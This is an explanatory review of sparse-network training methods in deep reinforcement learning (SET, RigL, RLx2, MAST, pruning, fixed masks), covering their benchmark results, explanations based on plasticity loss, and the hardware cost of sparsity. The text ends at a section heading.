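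TD3 also needed a change to the slowly updated copies of its networks that it uses to compute targets. Each update moves a copy only 0.5% of the way towards the current weights, so the copy keeps a small, shrinking weight for every connection that the current network has dropped, and would gradually become less sparse. After each update, the program therefore removes the copy's smallest weights until the copy is as sparse as before.

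Sokar and colleagues trained agents for a million steps on five tasks, with five seeds each. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The table shows the average return.

| Task | Dense | Fixed random mask | SET | SET against dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,153 | 10,584 | 11,460 | +3% |
| Walker2d | 4,042 | 3,951 | 4,871 | +20% |
| Hopper | 2,185 | 3,571 | 3,587 | +64% |
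| Ant | 4,288 | 4,149 | 5,012 | +17% |
| Humanoid | 3,809 | 4,989 | 5,238 | +38% |

The fixed mask achieved most of the two largest gains, so rewiring contributed little to them. On Hopper, the standard deviation of return was 1,224 for the dense agent and 71 for SET, so the sparse agent's advantage there may come mostly from failing less often. Sokar and colleagues did not test a narrower dense network, which might have had the same advantage.

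On HalfCheetah, the networks were 51% sparse, which reduced the arithmetic for training to 49% of the dense agents'. The sparse agents also needed 40–50% fewer steps to reach the dense agents' final return. Together, these savings would cut the arithmetic needed to reach that return to 25–30% of what the dense agents used.

Sokar and colleagues suspect that dense networks learn more slowly because they overfit the first data, which the agent collects by acting at random. To test this, they started dense and sparse agents on HalfCheetah with data from a partly trained agent. At first, the dense agent learned about as fast as the sparse one, as their explanation predicts. However, the HalfCheetah agent failed to learn properly at 80% sparsity.

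### Why very sparse critics go wrong

*RLx2* attributes such failures to the critic's training targets. A sparse critic has fewer weights to represent the value of every situation, so its estimates may be less accurate, and those estimates become part of its next targets. Inaccurate targets harm both RigL's weight updates and its choice of new connections, because it uses the gradients from these targets for both. On the pendulum task, RigL did better when a fully trained dense critic supplied the values.

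Another experiment removed self-generated targets altogether by training an actor for Ant to copy a trained expert. The actor used a fixed mask taken from an earlier run and did almost as well as a dense actor. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent with a fixed mask obtained in the same way did much worse than the dense agent.

RLx2 reduces the critic's influence on its own targets by including more real rewards. A target that looks n steps ahead is

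target_n = r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ · rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

and its expected error has two parts:

error = policy inconsistency + γⁿ · (fitting error of the critic)

The critic repeatedly fits new targets, so errors can build up. If each round of fitting adds an error of 1, always in the same direction, the total settles at 1 / (1 − γⁿ). With a typical γ of 0.99, going from one-step to three-step targets lowers the factor γⁿ only from 0.99 to 0.97, but it lowers the total error from 100 to about 34.

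Policy inconsistency arises because the stored rewards come from actions that an older version of the agent chose. If a robot used to stumble after a certain move, the stored rewards still reflect the stumble even if the current agent would stay upright. RLx2 therefore uses one-step targets early in training, when behaviour changes fastest, and switches to three-step targets later.

It also limits how outdated the data can get. Agents like these train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. At intervals, RLx2 takes the K oldest entries and compares each stored action aᵢ with the action π(sᵢ) that the current actor would choose in the same situation:

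D = (1/K) · Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖

If D is above a threshold, the program deletes the oldest entries until it is not.

The main test used TD3 and SAC (an actor-critic algorithm that also encourages varied actions) on four MuJoCo tasks with eight seeds. Returns are averaged over the four tasks and given as a percentage of the dense agent's return.

| | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept | 7.7% | 13.6% |
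| Training arithmetic | 8.1% | 14.9% |
| Return: small dense network | 57.0% | 76.9% |
| Return: fixed random mask | 59.3% | 72.4% |
| Return: SET | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| Return: RigL | 71.4% | 93.2% |
| Return: RLx2 | 99.7% | 105.2% |

This comparison favours RLx2 because, for each task, its designers chose the highest sparsity at which RLx2 stayed within 3% of the dense agent, then tested the other methods at that sparsity. SET or RigL might have matched the dense agent with somewhat more weights.

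Much of the improvement came from the better targets and data. When the other TD3 agents used the same targets and data, the fixed mask rose from 59.3% to 83.6% and SET from 65.2% to 90.4%. The small dense network gained less, rising from 57.0% to 70.1%. The longer targets mattered most on Hopper and Walker2d, where RLx2 with one-step targets reached only 78% and 74% of the dense return. On Ant, RLx2 reached 104% with either type of target.

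### Teams of agents

In a team, each agent's training data and targets are even less stable because its teammates are learning too. In *Value-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparse Training*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested sparse teams in simulated StarCraft battles, where each unit has its own agent and sees only part of the battlefield. In QMIX, one of the algorithms they used, each agent estimates the value of its own actions. During training, a mixing network combines these estimates into one for the whole team.

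Agents trained with SET, RigL, fixed masks or RLx2 all did poorly in one of the battles when they had 10% of the weights. Agents trained with MAST, Hu and colleagues' own method, won over 90% of the time. MAST rewires the network by RigL's rule but changes the targets and the training data in three ways.

First, it does not commit to one target length. The best length grew as the networks became sparser, and it also varied between tasks. MAST begins with one-step targets and later switches to an average over all lengths:

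target = (1 − λ) · (target₁ + λ · target₂ + λ² · target₃ + …)

With λ = 0.5, for example, the one-step target counts for half and the two-step target for a quarter.

The second change deals with overestimation. QMIX builds its targets from the highest estimated action values, which tend to be too high. If three actions are all worth 5 and the estimates are 4, 5 and 6, the highest is 6. MAST instead uses Soft Mellowmax, a softened maximum that also takes the lower estimates into account.

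Third, it keeps a small buffer of recent battles alongside the usual large one and draws a quarter of each training batch from the small buffer. This made sparse QMIX more stable but did not help dense QMIX.

Across three algorithms, each tested on four battles with eight seeds, MAST averaged 98–101% of the dense teams' win rate with 9–12% of the weights and 8–12% of the training arithmetic. With QMIX, ordinary sparse training did worse than a smaller dense network. SET reached 73%, RigL 65% and fixed masks 60%, compared with 77% for narrower dense networks. Here too, the sparsity was the highest at which the proposed method, MAST, stayed within 3% of the dense result.

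### Pruning makes wider networks useful

Sparse training can also help an agent use a bigger network. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) reports experiments with two Atari agents, DQN and an improved version called Rainbow. The researchers widened the agents' convolutional layers and applied gradual magnitude pruning, usually to 95% sparsity. Most tests used 15 games, five seeds and 40 million frames of play. They scaled scores to human performance and averaged the middle half so that a few extreme results didn't dominate.

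With a 15-layer image network, the dense agents performed worse as the layers grew wider, while the pruned agents performed better. The gains depended on the agent and the kind of network.

| Agent and network | Sparsity | Result of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 15-layer network, triple width | 90% or 95% | 33% better |
| DQN, 15-layer network, triple width | 99% | Performance maintained |
| DQN, 15-layer network, widened | 95% | Almost 60% better than the original dense network |
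| Rainbow, 15-layer network, widened | 95% | About 50% better than the original dense network |
| DQN, older and shallower network | 95% | Little improvement |
| SAC on MuJoCo, five times the width | Several levels | Better on 2 of 5 tasks |

The pruned agents beat the original dense network, so pruning did more than undo the harm from making the network too wide. The pruned agents may also end up with fewer weights than the original, although training starts with the full wide network. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights between two widened layers by nine, so keeping 5% of them leaves 0.45 times the original number.

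Obando-Ceron and colleagues confirmed the pruned agents' advantage on all 60 Atari games at triple width. Because wide networks may need a lower learning rate, the researchers also tried dividing the rate by the width factor. This improved the dense agents, but the pruned ones stayed ahead. They also stayed ahead with smaller and larger training batches. However, pruning brought no gain in a test that allowed only 100,000 actions in the game.

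In four games examined to find out why pruning helped, the pruned networks had smaller weights and fewer dormant neurons, which are neurons that have practically stopped responding. Both differences suggest less plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. However, pruning also outperformed several methods designed to keep weights small or restore plasticity, including periodically resetting the network and reviving dormant neurons, so these effects may be only part of the explanation. RigL helped less than gradual pruning, although Ma and colleagues later found that even fixed random masks can let agents benefit from larger networks.

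### Letting the agent choose its sparsity

Gradual pruning requires someone to choose the final sparsity in advance, and the right level depends on the task, the network and the length of training. Vincent, Faust and colleagues (2025), in *Eau De Q-Network*, let the training loss decide:

1. Five networks train side by side on the same targets, which come from one shared target network. The program adds up each network's loss.
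2. When the target network is due for replacement, the network with the lowest total loss takes its place.
3. That network also keeps a place among the next five. For each of the other four places, the program draws three networks at random and copies the one with the lowest loss.
4. The program prunes the duplicates a little further, and training continues.

At least one network always keeps the same sparsity as the target network. If every sparser network has a higher loss, the unpruned one wins and the sparsity stays where it is. A duplicate with sparsity s gets the new sparsity

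s′ = s + min(U · (1 − s) / m, 0.01 · (1 − s))

where m is the number of target replacements left and U is a random number between 0 and 3. At 60% sparsity with 500 replacements left, the first term is between 0 and 0.0024, and the second is 0.004. The duplicate's new sparsity is therefore between 60% and 60.24%.

Vincent and colleagues tested the method on ten Atari games with five seeds and on six MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds. It performed about as well as dense training across several network sizes, while a fixed schedule ending at 95% sparsity did badly on small networks. The method usually pruned larger networks further. In the smallest Atari network, which had about 326,000 weights, the lowest final sparsity was 79%, on Pong. The lowest on MuJoCo was 50%, on Humanoid.

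The small network reached at least 79% sparsity on every game, more than simple scaling would have predicted. An Atari network 12.4 times larger worked well with 5% of its weights, which is as many weights as 62% of the small network. That would suggest pruning the small network by only 38%.

The adaptive method's main benefit seems to be finding a suitable sparsity level. On MuJoCo, the fixed schedule matched the dense agent when given the final sparsity that the adaptive method had found. Because the adaptive method trains several networks at once, each training update took 1.55 times as much arithmetic as the fixed schedule for DQN and 4.03 times as much for SAC. Not having to try several sparsity levels might offset some of this extra computation. In SAC, the method prunes only the critic.

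In an offline version of the Atari test, where agents learned from recorded games, the small network outperformed the fixed schedule but did worse than the dense agent.

### Results from 2026

*RNM-TD3* trains agents with N:M structured sparsity, in which at most N of every M consecutive weights in a row are active. Under 2:4, the group 0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.5 keeps 0.8 and −0.5, the two largest in magnitude. The program stores the inactive weights but doesn't train them. If training moves −0.5 to −0.2, 0.3 replaces it at the next mask update.

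The experiments covered four MuJoCo tasks with 11 seeds. The table shows the return of the best pattern at each sparsity level, as a percentage of the dense agent's return.

| Sparsity | Ant | HalfCheetah | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 114% | 101% | 105% | 104% |
| 75% | 107% | 90% | 104% | 96% |
| 87.5% | 86% | 72% | 28% | 58% |

The gains at 50% are modest compared with the variation between runs. On Ant, the dense agent's return averaged 4,453 with a standard deviation of 1,320, so a 14% gain is about half a standard deviation. The collapse on Humanoid at 87.5% came largely from the starting weights. The method enlarges them to compensate for the missing connections, which can push the actor's outputs to their limits and make the agent repeat the same action. With ordinary starting weights, the sparse agent averaged 90% of the dense agent's return, though its results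 varied enormously.

Jin and colleagues tried changing the mask only once. Their method, Topology-Aware Revival, starts with a fixed mask and reactivates a few of the pruned connections at random before training. For a layer with N neurons on its two sides combined, K active weights and D pruned ones, it reactivates

R = min(D, max(½ · N · ln N − K, 0.01 · D))

The first term inside the maximum adds connections to layers too sparse to connect their neurons reliably. In the other layers, the second term adds 1% of the pruned connections.

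On Humanoid, with TD3, 70% sparsity and five seeds, the results depended on how the initial mask was chosen.

| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Dense | 6,597 |
| SET | 5,866 |
| RigL | 5,941 |
| Magnitude mask, before and after revival | 6,400 and 6,937 |
| Erdős–Rényi-type mask, before and after revival | 6,395 and 6,812 |
| SynFlow mask, before and after revival | 343 and 6,334 |

Revival greatly improved results with the SynFlow mask, which was chosen by scoring signal flow through the untrained network. The smaller gains elsewhere are harder to explain. In a 256-by-256 layer that keeps 30% of its weights, the number of weights kept, K, is 19,661 and ½ · N · ln N is only 1,597, so revival just adds 458 random connections. Including the same number of extra weights in the mask from the start gave no such gain. With only five seeds, part of the difference may be due to chance. On HalfCheetah,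 with three seeds, most of the revived agents did worse than the dense one.

### How much the set-up matters

*RNM-TD3* also reran Sokar and colleagues' method at 50% sparsity, using the same settings for all agents and a newer version of the tasks.

| Task | Original gain over dense | Gain in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +3% | +5% |
| Walker2d | +20% | +18% |
| Ant | +17% | −9% |
| Humanoid | +38% | +4% |

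On Humanoid, the sparse agent's return fell only slightly in the rerun, from 5,238 to about 5,060. Its lead over the dense agent shrank mostly because the dense agent improved from 3,809 to 4,868. RLx2 also did worse in the rerun, reaching between 64% and 83% of the dense return at 87.5% sparsity. But the rerun left out RLx2's multi-step targets and controlled buffer, so it mainly tested the rewiring rule.

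Differences in tuning can shift the results of these comparisons. Sokar and colleagues chose their sparse-training settings by random search but used published settings for their dense agents. Giving every method the same settings can instead put sparse agents at a disadvantage, since settings that suit a dense agent may not suit a sparse one. Graesser and colleagues tuned each method separately on the control tasks, which avoids some of this bias.

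A minor design choice can alter the comparison. *A Closer Look at Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that RigL did worse than pruning in DQN on several Atari games. Removing the biases, which are trainable constants that most networks add to each neuron's weighted sum, improved RigL and reduced the number of dormant neurons in its networks, but made pruning worse.

Even with better tuning, these benchmarks would not show whether the results carry over to other kinds of task. The agents play games or control simulated robots, often with networks of only a few hundred thousand weights. A physical robot also has worn parts and unreliable sensors, and its mistakes can have serious consequences.

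The savings in arithmetic are also mostly calculated rather than measured, and scattered zeros usually don't make networks much faster on ordinary graphics processors. RNM-TD3's regular pattern suits some existing chips, but its speed-up is also an estimate and applies only to computing the networks' outputs, not the gradients.

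## Experiments that separate rewiring from sparsity itself

A rewired sparse agent has fewer connections than a dense one, and its set of connections changes as it learns. If it earns a higher return, either difference could be the reason. An agent with a fixed random mask is sparse but isn't rewired. Comparing it with a dense agent shows the effect of sparsity, and comparing it with a rewired agent of the same density shows what rewiring adds.

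### Four training methods, three algorithms

Graesser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind. They trained agents with gradual magnitude pruning, fixed random masks, SET and RigL at sparsities from 50% to 99%, with at least ten seeds per experiment. They used DQN for 15 Atari games and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For five MuJoCo robots, they used SAC and PPO, another actor-critic algorithm.

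Agents with fixed masks did poorly. SET and RigL did significantly better but often fell short of gradual pruning, which has the advantage of starting with the full network. In almost all cases, the sparse networks beat dense networks with the same number of weights.

On average, rewired SAC and DQN agents matched the full-sized dense agent up to 80–90% sparsity, and their performance dropped beyond that. Results differed greatly between tasks. Rewired agents did better than the dense one on Humanoid and the game Ms. Pac-Man, but no sparse method matched the dense agent on Q*bert at any sparsity.

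The choice of network mattered more than the choice of sparse method. On Atari, replacing DQN's usual three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network roughly tripled the score before any pruning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that pruning 90% of the weights then raised the 15-layer network's score by another 50%, but neither helped nor harmed the original network.

In a separate test, Graesser and colleagues measured the effect of rewiring more directly. They trained SAC agents at 80% sparsity and varied the share of connections that SET and RigL replace at each update, where a share of zero means a fixed mask. Replacing some connections gave a small improvement, and it hardly mattered whether the share was 10% or 50%. They suspect that the task was too easy to show a larger benefit, since rewiring had helped much more on Humanoid and Atari.

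The PPO results provide little evidence about SET. Graesser and colleagues chose each method's settings by a search on one robot, Walker2d, and selected a replacement share of zero for SET with PPO, so the "SET" agents in the PPO tests never changed their connections. PPO's results also varied so much between runs that the differences between methods were less clear than with SAC.

### Noisy gradients and the choice of new connections

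Between 50% and 95% sparsity, RigL's gradient-guided growth had little advantage over SET's random growth. Graesser and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients themselves. For each weight, including the inactive ones, they compared the average gradient over a batch of examples with its spread:

signal-to-noise ratio = |μ| / σ

Here μ is the mean of the gradients in the batch and σ is their standard deviation. The ratio, averaged over all weights, was sometimes as low as 0.01, even early in training.

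Suppose a weight's true average gradient is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1 across examples. The average over a batch of 256 examples would typically be off by about 0.06, six times the true average. Ranking connections by such averages would mostly rank noise, so RigL's choices would be little better than random. Noise affects existing weights less because the training program smooths their gradients over many steps, whereas a new connection has no earlier gradients to smooth.

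The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every result. The ratio fell as sparsity rose, which should have removed any advantage RigL had. Yet RigL's few leads over SET came at very high sparsities, with a large one on Ms. Pac-Man and a moderate one on Pong. Graesser and colleagues measured the ratio only on the control tasks, and gradients may be less noisy on Atari.

### A newer comparison favours fixed masks

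The 2026 experiments on reviving pruned connections, which included ordinary fixed masks, SET and RigL, contradict Graesser and colleagues' ranking. The table shows Jin and colleagues' returns for the fixed random mask with Erdős–Rényi-type densities. Sparsity was 70% with TD3 and 80% with SAC. BipedalWalker is a simple two-legged robot.

| Algorithm and task | Dense | Fixed mask | SET | RigL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
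| TD3, HalfCheetah | 8,922 | 7,402 | 5,256 | 6,479 |
| TD3, BipedalWalker | 318 | 318 | 308 | 299 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 10,093 | 8,660 | 6,868 | 6,949 |
| SAC, BipedalWalker | 315 | 325 | 316 | 322 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 7,445 | 6,880 | 7,074 | 5,644 |

The fixed mask beat RigL in all five rows and SET in four. It also beat both on Humanoid with TD3.

This evidence is weaker than the older benchmark's. Humanoid had five seeds and the other tasks had three. SET's return on HalfCheetah with TD3 had a standard deviation of 2,784, more than half its average, so one or two failed runs could account for its last place. Jin and colleagues included SET and RigL only for reference, whereas Graesser and colleagues searched for good settings for each method. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of rewiring in small control networks can disappear with different settings.

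### Fixed masks in much larger networks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested sparsity without rewiring. They removed random weights once, before training, and never changed the mask. Their agents used SimBa, a recent network design with two features that make large networks easier to train. Layer normalization rescales the signals in each layer to a standard range. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so a signal can get through even if the block transmits it badly.

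The tasks were among the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots, and included making a humanoid and a four-legged "dog" walk and run. Ma and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG, a simpler relative of TD3, with eight seeds. The default SimBa agent has about 4.5 million weights. Dense agents improved as they grew to about 17 million weights, then got worse at larger sizes.

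In one experiment, Ma and colleagues enlarged the network but kept the number of active weights the same as in the best dense agent. For example, a network with room for 109 million weights has only 17 million active at about 84% sparsity. These larger sparse networks achieved higher returns than the best dense one.

Another experiment varied sparsity from 10% to 90% in agents of two sizes. The 109-million-weight agent improved as sparsity increased, with returns up to 40% above those of a dense agent of the same size. The 4.5-million-weight agent improved a little at low sparsity but did much worse at high sparsity. At 90% sparsity, the small agent had about 450,000 weights left and the large one had about 11 million.

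The 40% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of sparsity, because the dense agent in that comparison was already well past the size at which it performs best. The experiment with a constant number of weights is more convincing because its sparse agents beat the dense agent at its best.

### Measuring the loss of plasticity

Ma and colleagues used several measurements, most of them related to plasticity loss, to find out why large dense agents fail and sparse ones do not.

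**Effective rank.** A critic represents each situation as a list of numbers, called features. If two features always rise and fall together, the second adds no information. To count the independent ones, Ma and colleagues collected the features of many situations in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the features vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of singular values above a small threshold:

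effective rank = number of σⱼ > τ

If the singular values are 9, 3 and 0.001 and the threshold is 0.01, the effective rank is 2. On the humanoid running task, enlarging the dense agent from 4.5 million to 109 million weights lowered the critic's effective rank, so the critic made fewer distinctions between situations. Making the large agent sparser raised the rank close to its maximum of 256.

**Dormant neurons.** Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this measurement. They score each neuron by comparing its average activity with that of its layer:

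sᵢ = average of |hᵢ| / ((1/H) · Σₖ average of |hₖ|)

Here hᵢ is the output of neuron i, H is the number of neurons in the layer, and the averages run over many inputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four neurons whose average outputs are 2.4, 1.2, 0.36 and 0.04. The layer's average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its average output. The last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1, which makes the dormant ratio 25%, but no neuron is dormant at τ = 0.025.

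The share of dormant neurons in DQN agents rose throughout training. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with either fixed labels or labels that they reshuffled during training. The number of dormant neurons fell with fixed labels and rose with reshuffled ones, jumping at each shuffle. They also trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. The number still rose with the usual moving targets but fell with fixed random targets. Moving targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing data does.

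This fits a result from offline training, where Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that gradual pruning also helped agents that learned from recorded play of 17 Atari games, especially agents with wide networks. Adapting the network to new data cannot explain that gain, because no new data arrived, but the training targets still changed.

Dormant neurons usually stayed dormant, and pruning them did not change the agent's performance. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, instead reactivates them. It gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that it can start learning again with little effect on the network's output. Agents trained with ReDo had fewer dormant neurons and scored higher.

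In the SimBa experiments, the dormant ratio rose during training in the large dense critic but stayed low in the large sparse one. Actors showed little dormancy. A fixed mask cannot revive a neuron by giving it new connections, so sparsity must have kept the neurons from going dormant.

The **gradient norm** is the overall size of the gradient, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), taken over the active weights. If it shrinks towards zero, training barely changes the network. A small norm can also mean that the network has already learned its task, so the norm should be read alongside the returns. In the large dense critic, the norm collapsed late in training while returns were poor, which points to a loss of plasticity. The large sparse critic's norm did not collapse.

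Resetting a network, which means giving it new random weights during training, restores its plasticity but erases some of what it has learned. If plasticity loss is holding an agent back, a reset should help. Resets greatly improved the large dense agents but did not help the large sparse ones, and may have harmed them slightly. This is stronger evidence than the other measurements, which only link certain symptoms to poor returns.

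**Gradient interference.** Learning from one example can undo what the network learned from another. Ma and colleagues measured this by comparing the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ of pairs of examples:

C(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

The result is 1 if both examples push the weights in the same direction, −1 if they push in opposite directions and 0 if they don't affect each other. For a network with two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (−4, −3) give −24/25, or −0.96, so a small training step on one example harms the other almost as much as it helps the first. Gradients of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. Sparse and dense networks began training with similar values, but by the end the sparse networks' values were much closer to 0.

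Fewer shared connections could explain the weaker interference, but a network that has learned well might have weaker interference for other reasons. Ma and colleagues did not test whether reducing interference by other means would improve returns.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Graesser and colleagues found that fixed masks perform poorly, while Ma and colleagues found that agents with fixed masks can grow far beyond the usual limit. Both findings can be right because the two groups made different comparisons. Graesser and colleagues compared fixed masks with rewiring and with a dense network of the standard, well-tested size, while Ma and colleagues compared them only with dense networks. Ma and colleagues chose fixed masks to study sparsity separately from rewiring, so their results don't show whether rewired agents would have done even better.

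Network size also matters. Graesser and colleagues' SAC networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, so at 90% sparsity they would have only several thousand weights left, and a poor random choice of connections can remove something essential. A network with 11 million weights left can more easily tolerate a poor choice. The SimBa results show the same pattern, since high sparsity harmed the default-sized agent and helped the large one.

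The two studies also used different network designs. The SAC networks in the older benchmark lacked SimBa's normalization and residual connections, which may protect a sparse network from the weak signals that a fixed mask can cause.

Jin and colleagues provide a partial check by widening plain TD3 networks without changing the design. At a width of 1,024 neurons and 80% sparsity, agents with two of the three kinds of fixed mask beat the dense agent on Humanoid. The third kind, chosen by scoring signal flow before training, led to a return of only 207, about 3% of the dense agent's. So a fixed mask can help a wide network even without SimBa, but the benefit depends on how the mask is chosen.

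### Growing from sparse to dense

Some methods start sparse and add connections until the network is dense. If such an agent beats one that was dense throughout, the final number of connections cannot be the reason. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach, mainly with TD3. Their agents start with about 25% of the connections and go through three processes:

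1. At regular intervals, the program adds the inactive connections with the largest gradients, as RigL does. It adds fewer as training goes on.
2. After each round of growth, it removes connections of fully dormant neurons, up to a limit set by the number just added. The removed connections can return later.
3. When the share of active neurons stops changing much, the program more often draws training examples from the oldest quarter of the replay buffer. Liu and colleagues call this experience review.

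A simpler version of the method, which added connections at random, already beat ordinary TD3 on HalfCheetah, especially in larger networks. Choosing connections by gradient improved the result, and removing dormant neurons improved it further. With seven seeds, the full method outperformed resets, ReDo, layer normalization and another remedy for plasticity loss on four of five MuJoCo tasks.

Experience review addresses a cost of changing the network. Without it, some HalfCheetah agents forgot how to stand up after a fall. On Ant, the problem appeared only late in training:

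| Point in training | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 6,635 ± 245 | 6,674 ± 216 |
| Three quarters | 7,258 ± 152 | 6,897 ± 264 |
| End | 7,749 ± 128 | 7,235 ± 494 |

This is nearly the opposite of RLx2, which deletes the oldest experience when it no longer matches the agent's behaviour. RLx2's multi-step targets include several rewards that depend on outdated actions, while TD3's one-step targets depend much less on the agent's past behaviour.

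These experiments show that changing the network can help, but they don't separate the effect of growth from that of early sparsity. Liu and colleagues compared their method with dense agents, not with an agent that kept 25% of its connections throughout. Such an agent might have had some of the same advantage. They also varied the starting density on Ant, with three runs per setting. Returns were about 7,700 for agents that started with 20–30% of their connections, 6,963 for 15% and 7,255 for 35%. Agents that start sparser also grow more, so this test doesn't separate the two effects either.

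Growth mattered more in the critic than in the actor. Returns fell sharply when Liu and colleagues used a dense critic and grew only the actor, but fell less when they grew only the critic.

### Different methods for different parts of an agent

Ma and colleagues' 2025 study of module-specific training is the most direct comparison of fixed and changing masks in large agents. They used MR.Q, an agent with three parts. An encoder learns features from observations by predicting what will happen next, and a critic and an actor use those features. They varied the training method in one part at a time, comparing dense training with four methods at 60% sparsity: fixed random masks, RigL, gradual pruning and gradual growth. They also tried six network designs, with and without layer normalization and residual connections. The tasks were making the dog and the humanoid run, with eight seeds.

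At the default size, the training method made little difference to the critic or the actor. Clear differences appeared when the researchers made the networks three and five times as wide and deep.

| Part | Weights, smallest to largest | Dense training at large sizes | Best approach at large sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2 to 154 million | Works well with normalization and residual connections | Dense training is enough |
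| Critic | 3 to 139 million | Severe decline in most designs | RigL |
| Actor | 1.3 to 69 million | Collapses without residual connections | Fixed random mask |

The critic and actor experiments isolate the effect of rewiring better than any earlier experiment, because the fixed and rewired networks had the same size, design and sparsity. Rewiring kept more neurons active in the critic, but in the actor it brought little benefit and made the results vary more from run to run.

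The difference may arise because the critic learns from moving targets, which Sokar and colleagues identified as the main source of dormant neurons, and new connections can bring such neurons back into use. The actor may benefit less from rewiring because it loses less plasticity to begin with, and each change to its connections can disturb behaviour that already works. Ma and colleagues found that changing masks did help actors without layer normalization. This could explain why growing the actor still helped somewhat in Neuroplastic Expansion, which used plain networks.

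They then combined the best choice for each part in an agent with 362 million weights, using a dense encoder, a rewired critic and a fixed sparse actor. The original MR.Q design failed completely at that size. Adding residual connections prevented the failure, and the combination improved returns further. In a SAC agent with 207 million weights and no separate encoder, rewiring again helped the critic and harmed the actor.

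RigL also beat SET in the largest agent's critic, which it did not do in Graesser and colleagues' benchmark. Random growth may be too slow to find useful connections in such a large network, as Liu, Yin and colleagues suggested for SET on ImageNet. Noise may also matter less in the critic, since Graesser and colleagues measured a higher signal-to-noise ratio in critics than in actors. But the comparison in the largest agent covers only one task, making the dog run.

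The main experiments cover only two tasks, and the researchers chose 60% sparsity after preliminary tests, so the ranking might change at 90%. The version of gradual growth they tested also lacked experience review, which Liu and colleagues had found important late in training. Its weaker results are therefore not a fair measure of Neuroplastic Expansion.

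## Measured cost: arithmetic saved and time saved

The savings claimed for sparse agents are mostly reductions in the number of arithmetic operations. A fully connected network that keeps 10% of its weights needs a tenth of the multiplications, but it seldom runs ten times faster, and on a graphics processor (GPU) it can be slower than the dense network. Running time also depends on how quickly the weights reach the processor and how many training steps the network needs.

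### Counting one layer

A dense layer with 3,072 inputs and 768 neurons has 2,359,296 weights. If each neuron keeps 307 of its inputs, the layer has 235,776 weights and is 90% sparse.

A sparse layer also has to store the position of each weight, so that the program knows which input to multiply it by. A number up to 3,072 needs 12 bits, which in practice means 2 or 4 bytes. With 4 bytes for each weight's value, the totals are:

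| | Dense | Sparse, 2-byte positions | Sparse, 4-byte positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications per input | 2,359,296 | 235,776 | 235,776 |
| Values | 9.44 MB | 0.94 MB | 0.94 MB |
| Positions | none | 0.47 MB | 0.94 MB |
| Total storage | 9.44 MB | 1.41 MB | 1.89 MB |
| Reduction in storage | – | 6.7 times | 5 times |

Large networks often use 2 bytes per weight. A 4-byte position then takes up twice as much space as the value, and storage falls by a factor of only 3.3. A bitmap with one bit per possible position would take 0.29 MB, but the program would then have to work out from the bitmap where each weight belongs.

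### Why GPUs are faster with dense blocks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain how a modern GPU multiplies matrices. It copies a solid rectangular block of numbers from its main memory to a small, fast memory on the chip, and special circuits called Tensor Cores then multiply whole blocks at once. Scattered weights don't fit this procedure, because the GPU has to fetch inputs from irregular places and can reuse less of what it fetches.

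The GPU could save time by skipping blocks that contain only zeros, but random masks leave few small blocks like this and almost no large ones. At 90% sparsity, the chance that a block contains only zeros is 19% for 4 × 4 weights (0.9¹⁶) and about one in 500 billion for 16 × 16.

The alternative is to use the GPU's general-purpose circuits, which can handle individual weights. On Nvidia's H100, Tensor Cores do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second and the general-purpose circuits about 60 trillion. A network pruned to a tenth of its weights would therefore take about 1.6 times as long on the general-purpose circuits as the full network takes on Tensor Cores. Even with perfect software, the general-purpose circuits would be faster only if less than 6% of the weights remained. In tests, Gao and colleagues found an advantage only when less than 1% remained.

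Recent Nvidia GPUs can also speed up multiplication when the weights follow the 2:4 version of N:M sparsity, in theory doubling its speed. Gao and colleagues measured a generally smaller speedup, partly because the program must first compress the weights into the required format. The pattern also fixes sparsity at 50%, so a network with fewer weights gains no further speed from it.

Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match a dense one. Such a chip needs wiring to send each weight to the right multiplier, which takes up space that could hold more multipliers. If the chip moves weights in blocks instead, it mostly moves zeros. A sparse chip would therefore do fewer multiplications per second than a dense chip of the same size. But a sparse network also needs fewer multiplications, so a chip that lost half its multipliers to wiring could still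 be faster at 90% sparsity.

### Training saves less than running

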